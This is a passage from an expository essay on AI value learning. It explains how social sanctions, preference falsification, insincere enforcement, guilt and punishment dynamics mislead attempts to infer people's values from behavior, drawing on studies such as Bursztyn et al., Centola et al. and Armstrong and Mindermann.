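Few of these distinctions appear in research on making language models behave acceptably. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) reviews such research from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of papers on language technology. Its own definitions are close to the ones above. Values are abstract priorities that hold across situations, such as equality. Norms are expectations tied to a context or role, such as disclosing one's sources, and sanctions help maintain them. Morals are judgments of right and wrong, such as "lying is wrong", and carry a stronger sense of obligation than most everyday norms.

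Dönmez and Falenska started with the abstracts of 37,260 papers from 2022 to 2025 and kept the 1,089 that contained at least two keywords from a list that included "alignment", "value", "moral" and "preferences". Automatic topic grouping then removed papers on unrelated subjects such as medical text and code generation, leaving 790. Three annotators read the titles and abstracts, judged that 497 papers were about alignment, and kept the 281 that dealt with its social side and with text. They labeled each of these with the behavior its authors wanted from the system, such as avoiding toxic language or adapting to a user. Dönmez and Falenska closely read all the papers on values, morals and culture, and a selection of the rest.

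The annotators' most frequent label was "underspecified", meaning that the abstract did not make clear what behavior was wanted from the system. Many papers treated values or morals as the desired behavior itself, although they are reasons for calling a behavior desirable. In the largest group, of 75 papers, researchers trained or adjusted models on people's preference ratings, usually without an explicit account of the values, morals or norms behind those ratings. Some papers explicitly about values used the word for anything from prioritized rules to directions in a model's internal representations. Some papers on morality dealt with policy consistency or how a model corrects its own answers, without connecting either to a theory of morality. Others grounded their concepts in established questionnaires, such as those based on Schwartz's values.

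Dönmez and Falenska give few frequencies for these patterns, so it is hard to say how common each confusion is. Their review also covers norms less well than values and morals. They dropped "norm" from the keywords because it returned too many irrelevant papers, so they would have missed research on social norms that used none of the other terms. They acknowledge that other research communities may handle the concepts differently.

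They recommend that researchers state separately what behavior they want and which normative concept justifies it, and that nobody call preference ratings "human values" without justifying the label. Justifying it would often be hard, because an annotator who marks down a blunt answer may personally dislike bluntness, may expect most people to find it rude, or may think it wrong to speak to anyone that way. Krupka and Weber could distinguish a rater's opinion from the norm because they paid raters for identifying the norm, not for giving their own opinion. If the instructions don't tell annotators which of these to report, a model trained on their ratings learns an unknown mixture of them.

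## What enforcement does to the evidence about values

Researchers can at least tell annotators what to report, but what people do in front of others in everyday life depends both on what they want and on the consequences of acting differently. Sanctions bias this evidence in one direction, so a learner can't average the effect out as it could with noise. If the sanctions are strong enough, the learner will infer that people like a rule they would rather not have.

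### A rule that people keep and dislike

In 1932 the psychologist Richard Schanck described a religious community whose members publicly endorsed rules against gambling, smoking and drinking but broke them in private. *The Emperor's Dilemma* (Centola, Willer and Macy, 2005) cites it as a classic case. Suppose a value learner observes a man in a similar community who would rather have wine with his dinner than go without. Abstaining is worth −1 to him, compared with drinking. If a neighbor sees him drink, the resulting disapproval is worth −4 to him. The chance that a neighbor sees him is 0.75 when he dines in public and 0.05 at home.

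Let $v$ be the private value of complying with the rule, $c$ the cost of the sanction, and $q$ the chance that someone sees a breach. Complying then beats breaking the rule by $v + qc$. With two options and $\beta = 1$, the noisy-choice formula becomes

$$P(\text{comply}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(v + qc))}.$$

| | In public | At home |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that someone sees a breach | 0.75 | 0.05 |
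| Expected cost of the sanction | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| Net advantage of complying | 2.0 | −0.8 |
| Probability of complying | 88% | 31% |

A learner that has only the public data and no term for sanctions will estimate the value of abstaining at +2, because that value would make a man abstain 88 percent of the time. The true value is −1, so the learner infers that he likes the rule when he dislikes it. More data of the same kind would only make this wrong estimate more precise, with its standard error falling from about 0.3 after 100 public dinners to about 0.03 after 10,000. With these numbers, the learner gets the sign wrong whenever the chance that someone sees a breach is above one in four.

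The estimate of +2 works well for predicting what the man will do at the next public dinner, but not for other purposes. The learner would predict that he abstains on 88 percent of his evenings at home, when he actually abstains on 31 percent. An assistant that used the estimate to order his groceries would leave out the wine. If he moved to a town where nobody minded his drinking, the assistant would probably keep applying the old rule and leave out the wine there too.

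Data from both settings solve the problem, provided that the learner has a term for sanctions. The compliance rates of 88 and 31 percent correspond to net advantages of 2 and −0.8, which gives two equations:

$$v + 0.75c = 2, \qquad v + 0.05c = -0.8.$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $0.7c = 2.8$, so $c = 4$ and $v = -1$. Models that infer norms and desires jointly rely on contrasts like this one, usually with many more settings and unknowns.

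The calculation works only if the learner uses the $q$ that the man believes. Centola and colleagues cite research on an "illusion of transparency", a tendency to overestimate how well others can tell what we think or feel. Suppose the man similarly overestimates the chance that his neighbors find out about his drinking at home, and puts it at 0.30. He will then abstain on 55 percent of his evenings there. A learner that still assumes 0.05 will estimate the severity of the sanction at about 2.6 and the value of abstaining at about +0.07, which again has the wrong sign.

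The method also works only if he wants the same thing in private and in company. If he enjoys wine less in company, the learner will wrongly attribute the difference to his neighbors. And it needs data on his private behavior, which people in his position try hardest to hide. If he suspects that the assistant might tell someone, his home is no longer private when the assistant is there.

### What people conceal from one another

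The economist Timur Kuran called this kind of behavior preference falsification. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* quotes the definitions from his 1995 book, *Private Truths, Public Lies*. A person's private preference is the one he would express without social pressure, and his public preference is the one he conveys to others. He falsifies his preference when he chooses a public preference that differs from his private one. The man at the public dinner does this whenever he abstains only to avoid disapproval.

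Kuran had used the distinction to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone. In *Now out of Never* (1991), he argued that East Europeans had hidden their dislike of their governments, which misled everyone, themselves included, about the chances of a successful uprising. The argument is plausible but hard to test with historical cases like this, because other things change at the same time, and once a government has fallen, people have a reason to exaggerate their past opposition to it.

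Stronger evidence comes from Saudi Arabia, where Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, measured private opinions, beliefs about other people's opinions, and behavior in the same men. By custom, a Saudi husband usually has the final word on whether his wife takes a job. In a national survey of young married men in early 2018, only 4 percent had a wife who was working outside the home. A learner that treated household decisions as evidence of what husbands want would probably conclude that nearly all of them opposed it. (Other things also keep employment low, such as a shortage of suitable jobs, but the learner would have to know about them.)

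The main experiment involved 500 married men aged 18 to 35 from different parts of Riyadh. They attended in sessions of 30 men from the same area, and each man knew 15 of the other 29 on average. In an anonymous questionnaire, 87 percent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The researchers then paid the men for guessing correctly how many others in the room had agreed, and about three-quarters guessed too low.

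Half of the men, chosen at random, then learned the true number for their session. Finally, every man chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a mobile service that matched Saudi women with jobs. Among those who had not learned the true number, 23 percent chose the job service, and the share was 9 percentage points higher among those who had. The whole increase came from men who had underestimated the others' support.

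In the noisy-choice formula with $\beta = 1$, a rise from 23 to 32 percent is a shift of almost half a unit in favor of signing up. A learner with no term for what men expect of one another would have to attribute this to a change in what the men wanted, within a single session and after hearing one number. The more natural explanation is that they wanted much the same as before but had become less afraid of what their neighbors would think. Bursztyn and colleagues cannot completely rule out that some men changed their own opinion after hearing the number, because they did not ask the men again. But the effect was just as large among men who had supported women's work from the start.

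The effect was still present three to five months later, when the researchers telephoned the men. Among those who had learned the number, 16 percent said their wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 percent of those who had not. Six percent said their wives had been to an interview, compared with 1 percent of those who had not learned the number. The study was too small to detect a change in employment.

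Bursztyn and colleagues tested whether the men were merely telling researchers from foreign universities what they wanted to hear. In an online survey of about 1,500 men across the country, 82 percent agreed with the statement when asked directly, and 92 percent underestimated how many others did. Half of the respondents took part in a list experiment, which estimates how many people agree with a statement without revealing what any one person thinks. Each person in one group sees a list of policy positions and reports only how many they support. Another group sees the same list with the sensitive statement added. The difference between the two groups' averages estimates the share of people who agree with the statement. The result was 80 percent, almost the same as for the direct question.

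So the men seem to have answered honestly when they were anonymous. They were wrong about each other, which may have been due more to silence than to lying. In a further survey, many men reported rarely discussing the subject with male friends and relatives. Misperceptions were large among men who rarely discussed it and small among those who discussed it often.

The survey answers are also not a full account of what the men valued. Agreeing that women should be allowed to work is different from wanting one's own wife to work, and most men took the gift card even after learning the true number. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* put the same questions to male and female students at King Saud University in Riyadh and largely replicated the underestimation. It also asked them how women's employment affects the family, and those answers followed a markedly different pattern. A person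 may support women's right to work and still worry about how their employment affects the household.

### Enforcers who don't believe in the rule

Compliance is weak evidence of people's values when they fear sanctions, so a learner might look instead at who enforces a rule. It seems reasonable to assume that a neighbor who scolds the man for drinking really objects to drink. If so, the learner could estimate support for the rule by counting the people who enforce it.

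Centola and colleagues used a computer simulation to show how this could go badly wrong. They placed 1,000 people on a grid, each with eight neighbors. In the basic case, five people believe in a norm and cannot be pressured out of it, and the other 995 privately oppose it, some more strongly than others. Believers press their neighbors to comply when enough of those neighbors are breaking the norm. An opponent takes the share of his neighbors who are pressing for compliance and subtracts the share pressing against it. If the result is greater than the strength of his conviction, he complies. If it is greater by at least 0.125, which represents the burden of enforcing, he also starts to press others. For example, an opponent with a conviction of 0.2 complies when two of his eight neighbors press him to (0.25) and nobody presses the other way. When a third neighbor joins them (0.375), he becomes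 an enforcer.

At the start, everyone acts on their own belief and nobody enforces anything. If the five believers live far apart, little changes. If they live next to each other, their pressure usually turns a few weak-willed neighbors into enforcers, who then turn their own neighbors, until the norm covers the whole grid. Adding an equal number of equally stubborn opponents did not stop this.

The cascade depends on people seeing only their own neighborhood. When everyone could see everyone else, the opponents knew how few believers there were, and a cascade needed about a third of the population to believe. Replacing local ties with random distant ones also prevented cascades, once the researchers had replaced more than about a tenth of them. Centola and colleagues describe the opponents' mistake as a sampling problem. A learner that arrived after the cascade couldn't avoid it by taking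 a larger sample, however, because by then everyone complies and almost everyone enforces. In the run that the paper plots, the only people who aren't enforcing are the true believers, who have no need to. Counting scolds would find nearly unanimous support and would leave out exactly the people who meant it. (In a variant where enforcers gradually come to believe in the norm, it eventually collapses, because converts have nothing left to prove.)

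The simulation's most surprising assumption is that people will enforce a rule they dislike. Centola and colleagues suggest that people who comply only to fit in worry that others will see through them, so they enforce the rule to look sincere. Willer, Kuwabara and Macy tested this with three experiments in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms* (2009).

In the first, students tasted three samples of non-alcoholic wine and graded them from A to F over a computer network. Two samples came from the same bottle, and the third contained vinegar. Before grading, each student saw the grades of four other tasters, all simulated, who praised one of the identical samples and rated the other below the vinegar. A fifth simulated taster, who graded after the student, gave the identical samples the same grade. Of the 51 students whose data remained, 27 went along with the group at least partly, grading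 the identical sample it had rated poorly below the one it had praised.

The students then graded one another's skill as tasters. Some believed the grades were anonymous, and others believed the whole group would see them. When the grades were public, students who had gone along with the group marked down the lone dissenter and favored the four who had been wrong. When the grades were anonymous, they rated the dissenter higher. Students who had not gone along with the group favored the dissenter in both conditions.

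The second experiment replaced the wine with a passage of deliberate nonsense about physics and philosophy, which the researchers attributed to a Harvard professor. Students who graded it alone gave it between a C and a D on average, and those who graded it after four admirers gave it about a B minus. Again, those who had praised it were harder on a dissenter in public, but in anonymous grades they treated the dissenter and the admirers about the same.

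In the third experiment, 45 students read the same passage and a description of someone who had praised it in a group. They then guessed how this person had rated it earlier in a confidential questionnaire. The guesses averaged 7.73 out of 10 when the person had also given a critic of the passage a low competence score, and 6.31 when the person had scored the critic and a fellow admirer equally. Enforcing a view therefore made someone look more sincere, even to students who thought the passage was poor. A learner that treats enforcement as a sign of conviction would make the same inference as these students.

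In *Faking It Is Hard to Do*, Kim and Zuckerman Sivan point out that, if this claim is right, groups will keep enforcing norms as long as they have insecure members with a reason to look committed. Enforcement would then be partly a measure of insecurity. But the experiments don't show how common this is. Grading wine is very different from enforcing moral rules, and the students lost nothing by marking somebody down. Willer and colleagues also inferred private beliefs by comparing groups of students, so they can't tell whether any particular student enforced a view without holding it. False enforcement also seems to require some uncertainty. When simulated tasters in a pilot with 18 students praised wine containing vinegar, the students ignored them.

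The experiments do offer a learner a better kind of evidence, which is anonymous enforcement. Willer and colleagues treat it as the test of whether somebody really thinks that others ought to follow a norm, because a person gains no reputation by it. If the man's neighbor complains about drinkers only when other people are listening, the complaint is weak evidence of the neighbor's values, and an anonymous complaint would be stronger evidence.

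### Guilt, and rules that people want but break

The comparison between public and private behavior has another weakness, which better data on detection wouldn't fix. It identifies a sanction by the fact that the sanction depends on somebody seeing the breach. Guilt doesn't depend on that. Suppose that the man has internalized the rule, so that he feels bad about drinking even when he is alone, and call the cost of this feeling $g$. The net advantage of complying is now

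$$v + g + qc.$$

Since $g$ is the same in public and at home, we can infer only the sum $v + g$ from behavior in the two settings. One man may mildly prefer to drink and feel no guilt about it ($v = -1$, $g = 0$). Another may badly want to drink and feel very guilty ($v = -3$, $g = 2$). Both abstain 88 percent of the time in public and 31 percent at home, and observing them at other values of $q$ would not distinguish them.

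Whether this matters depends on what the learner is for. If it only has to predict what the two men will do in their present community, the sum is enough. If it is meant to help them live as they want, it has to determine whether the second man's guilt is one of his values or a burden from his upbringing, and he might describe it either way. If his guilt faded after some years away, he would start to behave quite differently from the first man, and a learner that had stored only the sum would not have predicted the change.

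Private behavior can also make people seem to care less about a rule than they do. People sometimes break rules that they want to keep in force, unlike the rule-breakers discussed so far, who would be happier without the rule. Suppose ten boats share a fishing ground with a quota. A boat that exceeds its quota earns an extra 1.5 from the catch, but the damage to the stock costs every boat 0.5, including that one. Its owner therefore gains 1 by exceeding the quota, whatever the others do. Complying has a private value of −1 to him, as abstaining did for the man with the wine. If the sanctions and the chances of detection are also the same, compliance is again 88 percent when others are likely to see and 31 percent when they aren't.

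Yet if all ten boats exceed the quota, each one gains 1.5 and loses 5, leaving it 3.5 worse off than if they had all kept to it. Each owner would gain by voting for a strict quota with inspectors on every boat, including his own, if his share of the cost was below 3.5. Someone who evades taxes may support more audits for a similar reason: he would like to be the exception, but he would rather pay along with everyone else than live in a country where nobody pays.

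A learner that correctly recovers −1 for the fisherman has measured how he feels about keeping to the quota himself, given whatever the others are doing, but not how he feels about there being a quota. The two differ whenever a rule protects people from one another. A learner that treated them as the same might recommend removing the inspectors, which would be disastrous for all the fishermen it had studied. If most of the drinkers privately dislike their rule, the same recommendation might be a relief to them. The learner could not distinguish the two cases from the record of who complied, where, and how often.

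To distinguish them, it needs evidence of how people choose between rules, such as votes or money they contribute toward enforcement. Some experiments provide this kind of evidence. Willer and colleagues cite Toshio Yamagishi's work on public-goods games, in which each player can contribute to a common fund or keep the money and still benefit from what the others put in. Yamagishi found that players set up systems of sanctions in direct response to the risk that others would free ride. Ernst Fehr and colleagues found that players punish those who don't contribute, even when doing so costs more than they can hope to gain.

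These experiments show that people want enforcement when free riding threatens a common good. They are less direct evidence that the free riders themselves want it, which is what the fisherman's case requires. People may also punish for bad reasons. Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner found that players who couldn't talk to one another sometimes overused sanctions. Given the wine experiment, we should probably discount support for enforcement that people express in front of others, so a secret ballot on the quota would be much better evidence than a speech at the harbor.

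### What behavior alone cannot settle

All of these calculations assume the noisy-choice formula, and therefore that the man tends to choose what is better for him. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) concluded in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a learner could infer almost nothing without an assumption like this.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair $(p, R)$. The reward function $R$ measures how good each action is in each situation. The planner $p$ turns a reward function into a policy, which specifies what the person does in every situation. The planner contains all of the person's biases, mistakes and habits of thought. The learner has only the policy to work from. To make its task as easy as possible, they assume it is given the policy in full, so it can already predict everything the person will do. It must then infer which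 planner and which reward function produced the policy.

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs that policy. Behavior therefore doesn't rule out any reward function unless the learner assumes something about the planner. They also cite an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever a machine does without such an assumption, there is some reward function on which it does at least half as badly as it could.

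Results like this are common in the theory of learning, and the usual answer is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to show that this doesn't help. They measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and describe three absurd pairs that fit any policy:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner just outputs the policy.
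- The person wants to do exactly what he does in every situation, and the planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person wants to avoid doing exactly what he does, and the planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Any program that contains the person's true planner and reward function can compute the policy by running the planner on the reward function. A few more lines of code turn the policy into any of the absurd pairs. Those pairs therefore can't be much more complex than the true pair, so a learner can't rule them out by preferring simplicity.

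The same goes for a pair that has the true reward function backward. If every reward in the correct pair is reversed, and the planner is reversed so that it treats good as bad, the two reversals cancel out. The behavior stays the same, and the program is hardly any longer. This is a serious problem for Sezener's search through all possible programs, because a preference for simpler programs can't reliably distinguish the true reward function from its reverse.

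Armstrong and Mindermann also claim that the pair we would recognize as reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones, so a preference for simplicity would favor the absurd ones. They offer this as a conjecture, with mostly qualitative support. A reasonable account of someone's biases has to include a lot of detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, within and between cultures. The conjecture seems likely enough, but it is less secure than the argument about reversal. Both depend on a "reasonable" programming language in which operations like reversing a planner are short, and there is no settled definition of such a language.

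To construct the reversed pair for the man with the wine, suppose that he values abstaining at +1 and his neighbors' disapproval at +4, and that he tends to choose whatever is worse for him ($\beta = -1$). The formula then gives 88 percent compliance in public and 31 percent at home, as before. Observing more dinners, or more kinds of dinner, would never provide evidence against this explanation. This differs from the case of the learner that left out sanctions altogether. Armstrong and Mindermann distinguish ambiguities that a learner can resolve by watching people in enough different environments from those that irrationality creates, which may remain after any amount of watching. Comparing public and private behavior resolves an ambiguity of the first kind, once the learner has assumed that people choose more or less sensibly.

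Suppose the learner doesn't know whether the man chooses well or badly, and leaves $\beta$ open. From the two settings, it can infer that $\beta c = 4$ and $\beta v = -1$. If it also assumes that disapproval is unpleasant, so that $c$ is positive, then $\beta$ must be positive and $v$ must be negative. The learner can then conclude that the man dislikes the rule, and reject the backward explanation that he likes it but chooses against his preferences. This inference relies on a fact about how groups control their members, but needs no general theory of rationality beyond the form of the formula.

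Armstrong and Mindermann call an assumption of this sort normative, meaning that it concerns what people want or what counts as choosing well, and that observed behavior can't establish it. They think people must share many such assumptions, since we constantly judge one another's wishes and mistakes and often agree. The assumption that disapproval hurts is about as safe as any of these, but some people enjoy scandalizing their neighbors, and the learner would again get their values backward.

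The assumption fixes the sign of $v$ but not its size, because a man with weak preferences who chooses carefully behaves like a man with stronger ones who chooses carelessly. It also doesn't separate guilt from desire or show whether the fisherman wants his quota. Nor does it establish that what the man does at home is what he really wants. Perhaps he has been trying for years to stop drinking, and joined the community hoping its disapproval would help. The wine at home would then be a lapse, and his public behavior would be closer to his considered view, although his choices could be exactly the same. The learner could ask him, preferably in private. His answer would help, but Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's judgments about their own values can change even with the order of the questions.

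## Where norms come from, and whether their origin matters

The man with the wine may be able to say what he wants, but he is less likely to know why his community forbids drinking. Similarly, the fathers in the office may not know why their colleagues expect them back after two weeks. Social scientists have proposed several explanations for a group's norms. Social scientists disagree about who benefits from a norm, so they also make different predictions about what would change it.

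### Coordination and cooperation

Some rules solve coordination problems, in which people need to do the same thing but don't much mind what it is, as with the stock traders' finger signals. The philosopher David Lewis gave the classic account in *Convention* (1969). If a norm comes from a coordination problem, we should expect different groups to settle on different rules and to need little punishment to maintain them. The rule should also change quickly once everyone is sure that everyone else will change too, as when Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right on one morning in September 1967.

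This fits the drinking rule badly, because the man would rather drink regardless of what his neighbors do. The office rule might be partly a convention, if teams plan their work assuming that fathers return after two weeks. But then a father who gave a year's notice of a longer leave would cause no trouble, and his colleagues would have no reason to think less of him.

A broader theory holds that moral rules help people cooperate, and that coordination is only one of the problems these rules solve. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, used game theory to list seven kinds of cooperation. They predicted that people everywhere would consider behavior of each kind morally good. To test this, they used an archive of ethnographies, the descriptions anthropologists write after living in a society. They collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms in 60 societies,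 chosen to represent every major world region. Two of the researchers read every paragraph and recorded whether people in that society considered each behavior good or bad. A third coder, who didn't know the hypothesis, checked the 1,426 paragraphs that seemed relevant.

| Behavior | Problem it addresses | Societies where observed (of 60) | Observations, good / bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping kin | Promoting the survival of relatives | 47 | 214 / 0 |
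| Helping one's group | Coordinating for mutual benefit | 44 | 127 / 0 |
| Reciprocating | Free riding | 43 | 151 / 0 |
| Being brave | Conflict, settled by a show of strength | 32 | 101 / 0 |
| Respecting superiors | Conflict, settled by submission | 35 | 133 / 0 |
| Dividing disputed resources | Conflict, settled by bargaining | 9 | 17 / 0 |
| Respecting property | Conflict, settled by prior possession | 54 | 218 / 1 |

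The single exception comes from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired open theft because it showed that the thief feared no one. Curry and colleagues interpret this as one kind of cooperation overriding another, since a show of strength can settle a conflict without a fight. Seven other paragraphs show that the Chuuk approved of respecting property.

This is good evidence that approval of these behaviors is very widespread, but the method partly explains the near-perfect score. The coders could count the mere mention of "property rights" as approval. At first they also disagreed fairly often about whether a paragraph expressed a moral view, especially for fairness, although never about whether the view was positive or negative. More importantly, a search for cooperative behavior can't show how much of morality has nothing to do with cooperation. In a comment published with the study, the psychologist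 Paul Bloom gave rules about sex and the treatment of the dead as examples. The authors replied that many sexual rules may turn out to solve cooperative problems on closer inspection, but this has yet to be shown. The philosopher David Wong suspected that the concept of cooperation might be too broad to settle which rules suit which conditions. If bravery, submission, revenge and even open theft can all count as cooperation, it is hard to see what would be evidence against the theory.

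A value learner would also need data on how people rank these behaviors, which the study could not measure. The study reports only an impression that family came before the group in some societies and after it in others. Nine of the 18 further conflicts between values that it found were between family and group. Data showing only that everyone approves of loyalty to both would not let a learner predict whether a fisherman would report his brother for exceeding the quota.

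### Power and status

Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels wrote that the ruling ideas of every age are the ideas of its ruling class. If norms are tools of the powerful, they should reflect the interests of whoever can easily impose sanctions, and they should change when those people lose their position or want something else.

The psychologists Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban, also commenting on Curry and colleagues, described an experiment that makes part of this plausible. Two players earned a sum of money together, and one did three times as much work as the other. The harder worker thought it fairer to divide the money in proportion to the work, while the other thought an equal split was fairer. Both rules are recognizably norms of fairness, and each player favored the one that paid them more. The experiment shows what the two parties would try to impose, but not that the stronger party's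 version becomes the norm.

The evidence on deference is harder to interpret. People in 35 of the 60 societies praised respect for superiors, which the cooperative theory explains as a way to avoid destructive fights. But a landlord also benefits if his tenants think it virtuous to defer to him. To distinguish these explanations, we would need to know how the tenants fare when the norm lapses. If they end up in destructive fights, the norm was helping them too, but if they just keep more of the harvest, it probably wasn't.

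Power may explain how a norm began without explaining why it persists. The Saudi custom about wives' jobs looks like a rule men made for their own benefit, but it seems to have persisted partly because husbands misjudged one another's opinions.

On another account, norms are the rules by which people compete for status. Groups would then admire behavior that requires sacrifice or is hard to fake, and the standard would tend to rise as more people met it, because meeting it would no longer set anyone apart. The Chuuk thief fits this well, as do the students who marked down a dissenting wine taster only when others could see their grades. Wei Dai, who writes about AI alignment, has used this account to argue for caution about learning human morality. Its weakness is that people can compete over almost anything, so it predicts how they will treat a standard better than which standard they will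 have.

These explanations would lead a learner to make different predictions about the office. Suppose the firm starts to hire a temporary replacement for every father on leave. If colleagues resented long absences because they had to do the extra work, the two-week rule should weaken. If the rule suits managers, it may survive as long as they have to pay for the replacements from their own budgets. If the fathers are competing to look devoted to their jobs, returning early will impress people as much as before.

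### How punishment can hold any rule in place

All these explanations assume that a norm benefits someone. In *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (1992), Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed that a norm can persist without benefiting anyone.

Suppose that complying with a rule costs a person 2, and that five punishers will each impose a loss of 1 on anyone who breaks it. Let $B$ be whatever the person gains from other people's compliance. If he complies, he ends up with $B - 2$. If he breaks the rule, he still gets $B$, because the others are still complying, but he loses 5 to the punishers. The advantage of complying is

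$$(B - 2) - (B - 5) = 3.$$

$B$, the benefit a person gets from others' compliance, cancels out. It could be large, as with a rule that everyone helps to repair the irrigation ditches, zero, as with a rule that everyone burns part of the harvest, or negative, if each person's compliance harms the others. We can subtract any benefit he gets from his own work on the ditches from the cost of 2, and in a large group that benefit is usually very small. With $m$ punishers who each impose a loss of $p$, a rule with cost $c$ is worth following whenever $mp > c$, whatever the rule requires. Studies of artificial societies have also found rules with no direct benefit.

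The calculation assumes there are five punishers, but punishing takes effort and may provoke retaliation. Suppose each punisher loses 0.2 by punishing an offender. Someone who complies but leaves the punishing to others avoids that loss and gets the same $B$. If these people, called second-order free riders, replace the punishers one by one, the expected loss for breaking the rule falls from 5 to 4, and so on. When only one punisher remains, a person loses 1 by breaking the rule and 2 by keeping it, so people stop complying.

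Boyd and Richerson answered with a strategy they called moralistic. A moralist complies, punishes people who break the rule, and also punishes people who fail to punish. If one of the five now lets an offender off, he avoids a loss of 0.2, but the other four each impose a loss of 1 on him. $B$ cancels out of this calculation as well. The strategy is stable only once moralists are common, because a lone moralist would lose by punishing everybody and would impose too small a loss to change anyone's behavior. The result is therefore a much better explanation of how a useless norm can persist than of how it starts.

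Where punishers personally gain more than they lose by punishing, punishment can spread even if nobody punishes those who fail to punish. But Henrich and Boyd (2001) report that in the 1992 analysis it never became more than moderately common, because people who cooperated without punishing could exploit those who punished. Their own solution relies on conformity. When nearly everyone complies, there are few offenders to punish, and even fewer people to punish for letting offenders off. Punishers then lose so little that even a weak tendency to copy the majority can outweigh the loss.

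Other models rely on competition between groups. Bowles and Gintis, in *Evolution of Strong Reciprocity*, propose that many people are disposed to punish those who break norms that benefit the group, even when punishing leaves them worse off. Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003), in *The evolution of altruistic punishment*, found that cooperators are always at a disadvantage to free riders in the same group, but that the disadvantage of punishing shrinks as free riders become rare. Punishers may therefore survive even if groups with many of them have only a fairly weak advantage over other groups.

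In *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* (2015), Krasnow, Delton and colleagues argue that punishment can evolve without competition between groups. In their simulations, punishers can let some offenders go, punished free riders can start to cooperate, and individuals belong to several groups at once. Punishment then evolves because it benefits the individual who punishes. Scientific American's *Punishing Cheaters* describes a model by Boyd in which people first signal their willingness to punish, for example with an angry look, and punish only if a quorum signals. This coordination can also reduce the burden on each punisher, since more punishers share it.

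These models of punishment also predict different kinds of norms. If groups with better norms outcompete or replace others, the surviving norms should mostly benefit groups. If punishment spreads because punishers gain from it, we should expect norms that benefit punishers. With only moralists or conformists, there is no such tendency, and a harmful norm could last as easily as a useful one.

The experimental evidence doesn't decide between them. Players in laboratory games will pay to punish free riders. The philosopher of economics Francesco Guala argued in 2012 that this reveals a psychological tendency but doesn't show that such punishment sustains cooperation outside the laboratory. He found no good evidence that small egalitarian societies depend on costly punishment, and noted that real institutions usually coordinate punishment and reduce the burden on those who punish. This is a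 serious objection to theories of self-sacrificing punishers, but it barely affects Boyd and Richerson's inequality, because people give up almost nothing by gossiping and five neighbors who gossip can still impose a loss of 5.

The previous section's simulation showed that people may enforce a rule they dislike. This result shows that even when everyone enforces a rule sincerely, their enforcement gives a value learner no evidence that the rule benefits anyone.

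### Using a norm's function to extend it

Knowing what a norm does for people can help a learner predict how they would want to apply it in new circumstances. In Sotala's case of the landowner and the airplane, the old rule that ownership extended upward without limit had protected people who wanted to build, farm and grow trees without interference. An airplane at ten thousand feet doesn't interfere with any of this, and Justice William Douglas warned in the 1946 decision that the rule would expose every long flight to "countless trespass suits".

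The facts of that case, *United States v. Causby*, make it an even better example than Sotala's account suggests. The Causbys raised chickens beside an airfield in North Carolina, where military planes came in to land 83 feet above their property. The noise frightened the birds so badly that many flew into the walls and died. The Court rejected the old rule of unlimited ownership of the sky but held that the government had to compensate the family, because flights this low interfered with their use of the land. A learner given only the old rule would have forbidden high flights as well as low ones, while one told only that the air was now a public highway might have permitted both.

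A norm's function is hard to identify correctly. Smith and Kurzban cite the Indian prohibition on killing cows as a norm that causes hunger and helps nobody. The anthropologist Marvin Harris argued in 1966 that it made economic sense, because farmers needed cattle for plowing, milk and dung. A learner that relied on Harris's explanation might predict that the norm would weaken as farmers bought tractors, and might be badly wrong if people had come to hold cows sacred for their own sake. A plausible function is easy to invent for almost any norm, so before relying on one, a learner would need evidence that the norm had varied with the problem it supposedly solved.

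*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* goes further and proposes defining human values through the theory of how they evolved. Such a theory could explain why people value things and when their judgments are likely to go wrong, which is often in circumstances unlike those in which the judgments evolved. The essay avoids deriving morality from biology by using words like "should" only to describe how people tend to judge. But it also recommends against giving moral weight to AI systems, because moral intuitions evolved for dealing with other evolved beings, with whom we might form alliances. The essay presents this as practical advice, but the origin of a concern doesn't settle how far people should extend it. For example, our inability to form alliances with whales is a poor reason to stop caring about them.

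### Debunking values by their origins

Rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) uses a thought experiment to show how a belief's origin can still undermine your reason for holding it. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that somebody gave you a pill designed to produce this belief. The belief may still be true (one species is in fact native to Australia), but you no longer have a good reason to hold it, because the pill would have produced it whether or not it was true.

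Evolutionary debunking arguments treat natural selection as such a pill:

1. Natural selection strongly shaped our values.
2. Natural selection does not track moral truth.
3. Therefore our values are unjustified.

One reply to the first premise is that it is truer of some values than of others. Evolution may explain why nearly everyone favors their family, but the norms of a particular office or the Saudi custom about wives' jobs vary too much over time and between places for natural selection to have fixed them. Some philosophers therefore aim the argument only at certain values, such as egoism, the desire for retribution, or the belief that humans matter more than other animals.

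The second premise assumes that there is a moral truth independent of what people think. The philosopher Sharon Street, who made one of the best-known arguments of this kind, concluded instead that moral facts depend on our attitudes. If so, the moral facts would have been different had we evolved differently, and the evolutionary origin of our values would not discredit them. Dale and Saad doubt that this protects our values completely. If the moral facts are whatever people would accept after informed reflection, someone who learned how a value had evolved might reject it. Other critics think the debunking argument proves too much, because similar reasoning would undermine many of our non-moral beliefs.

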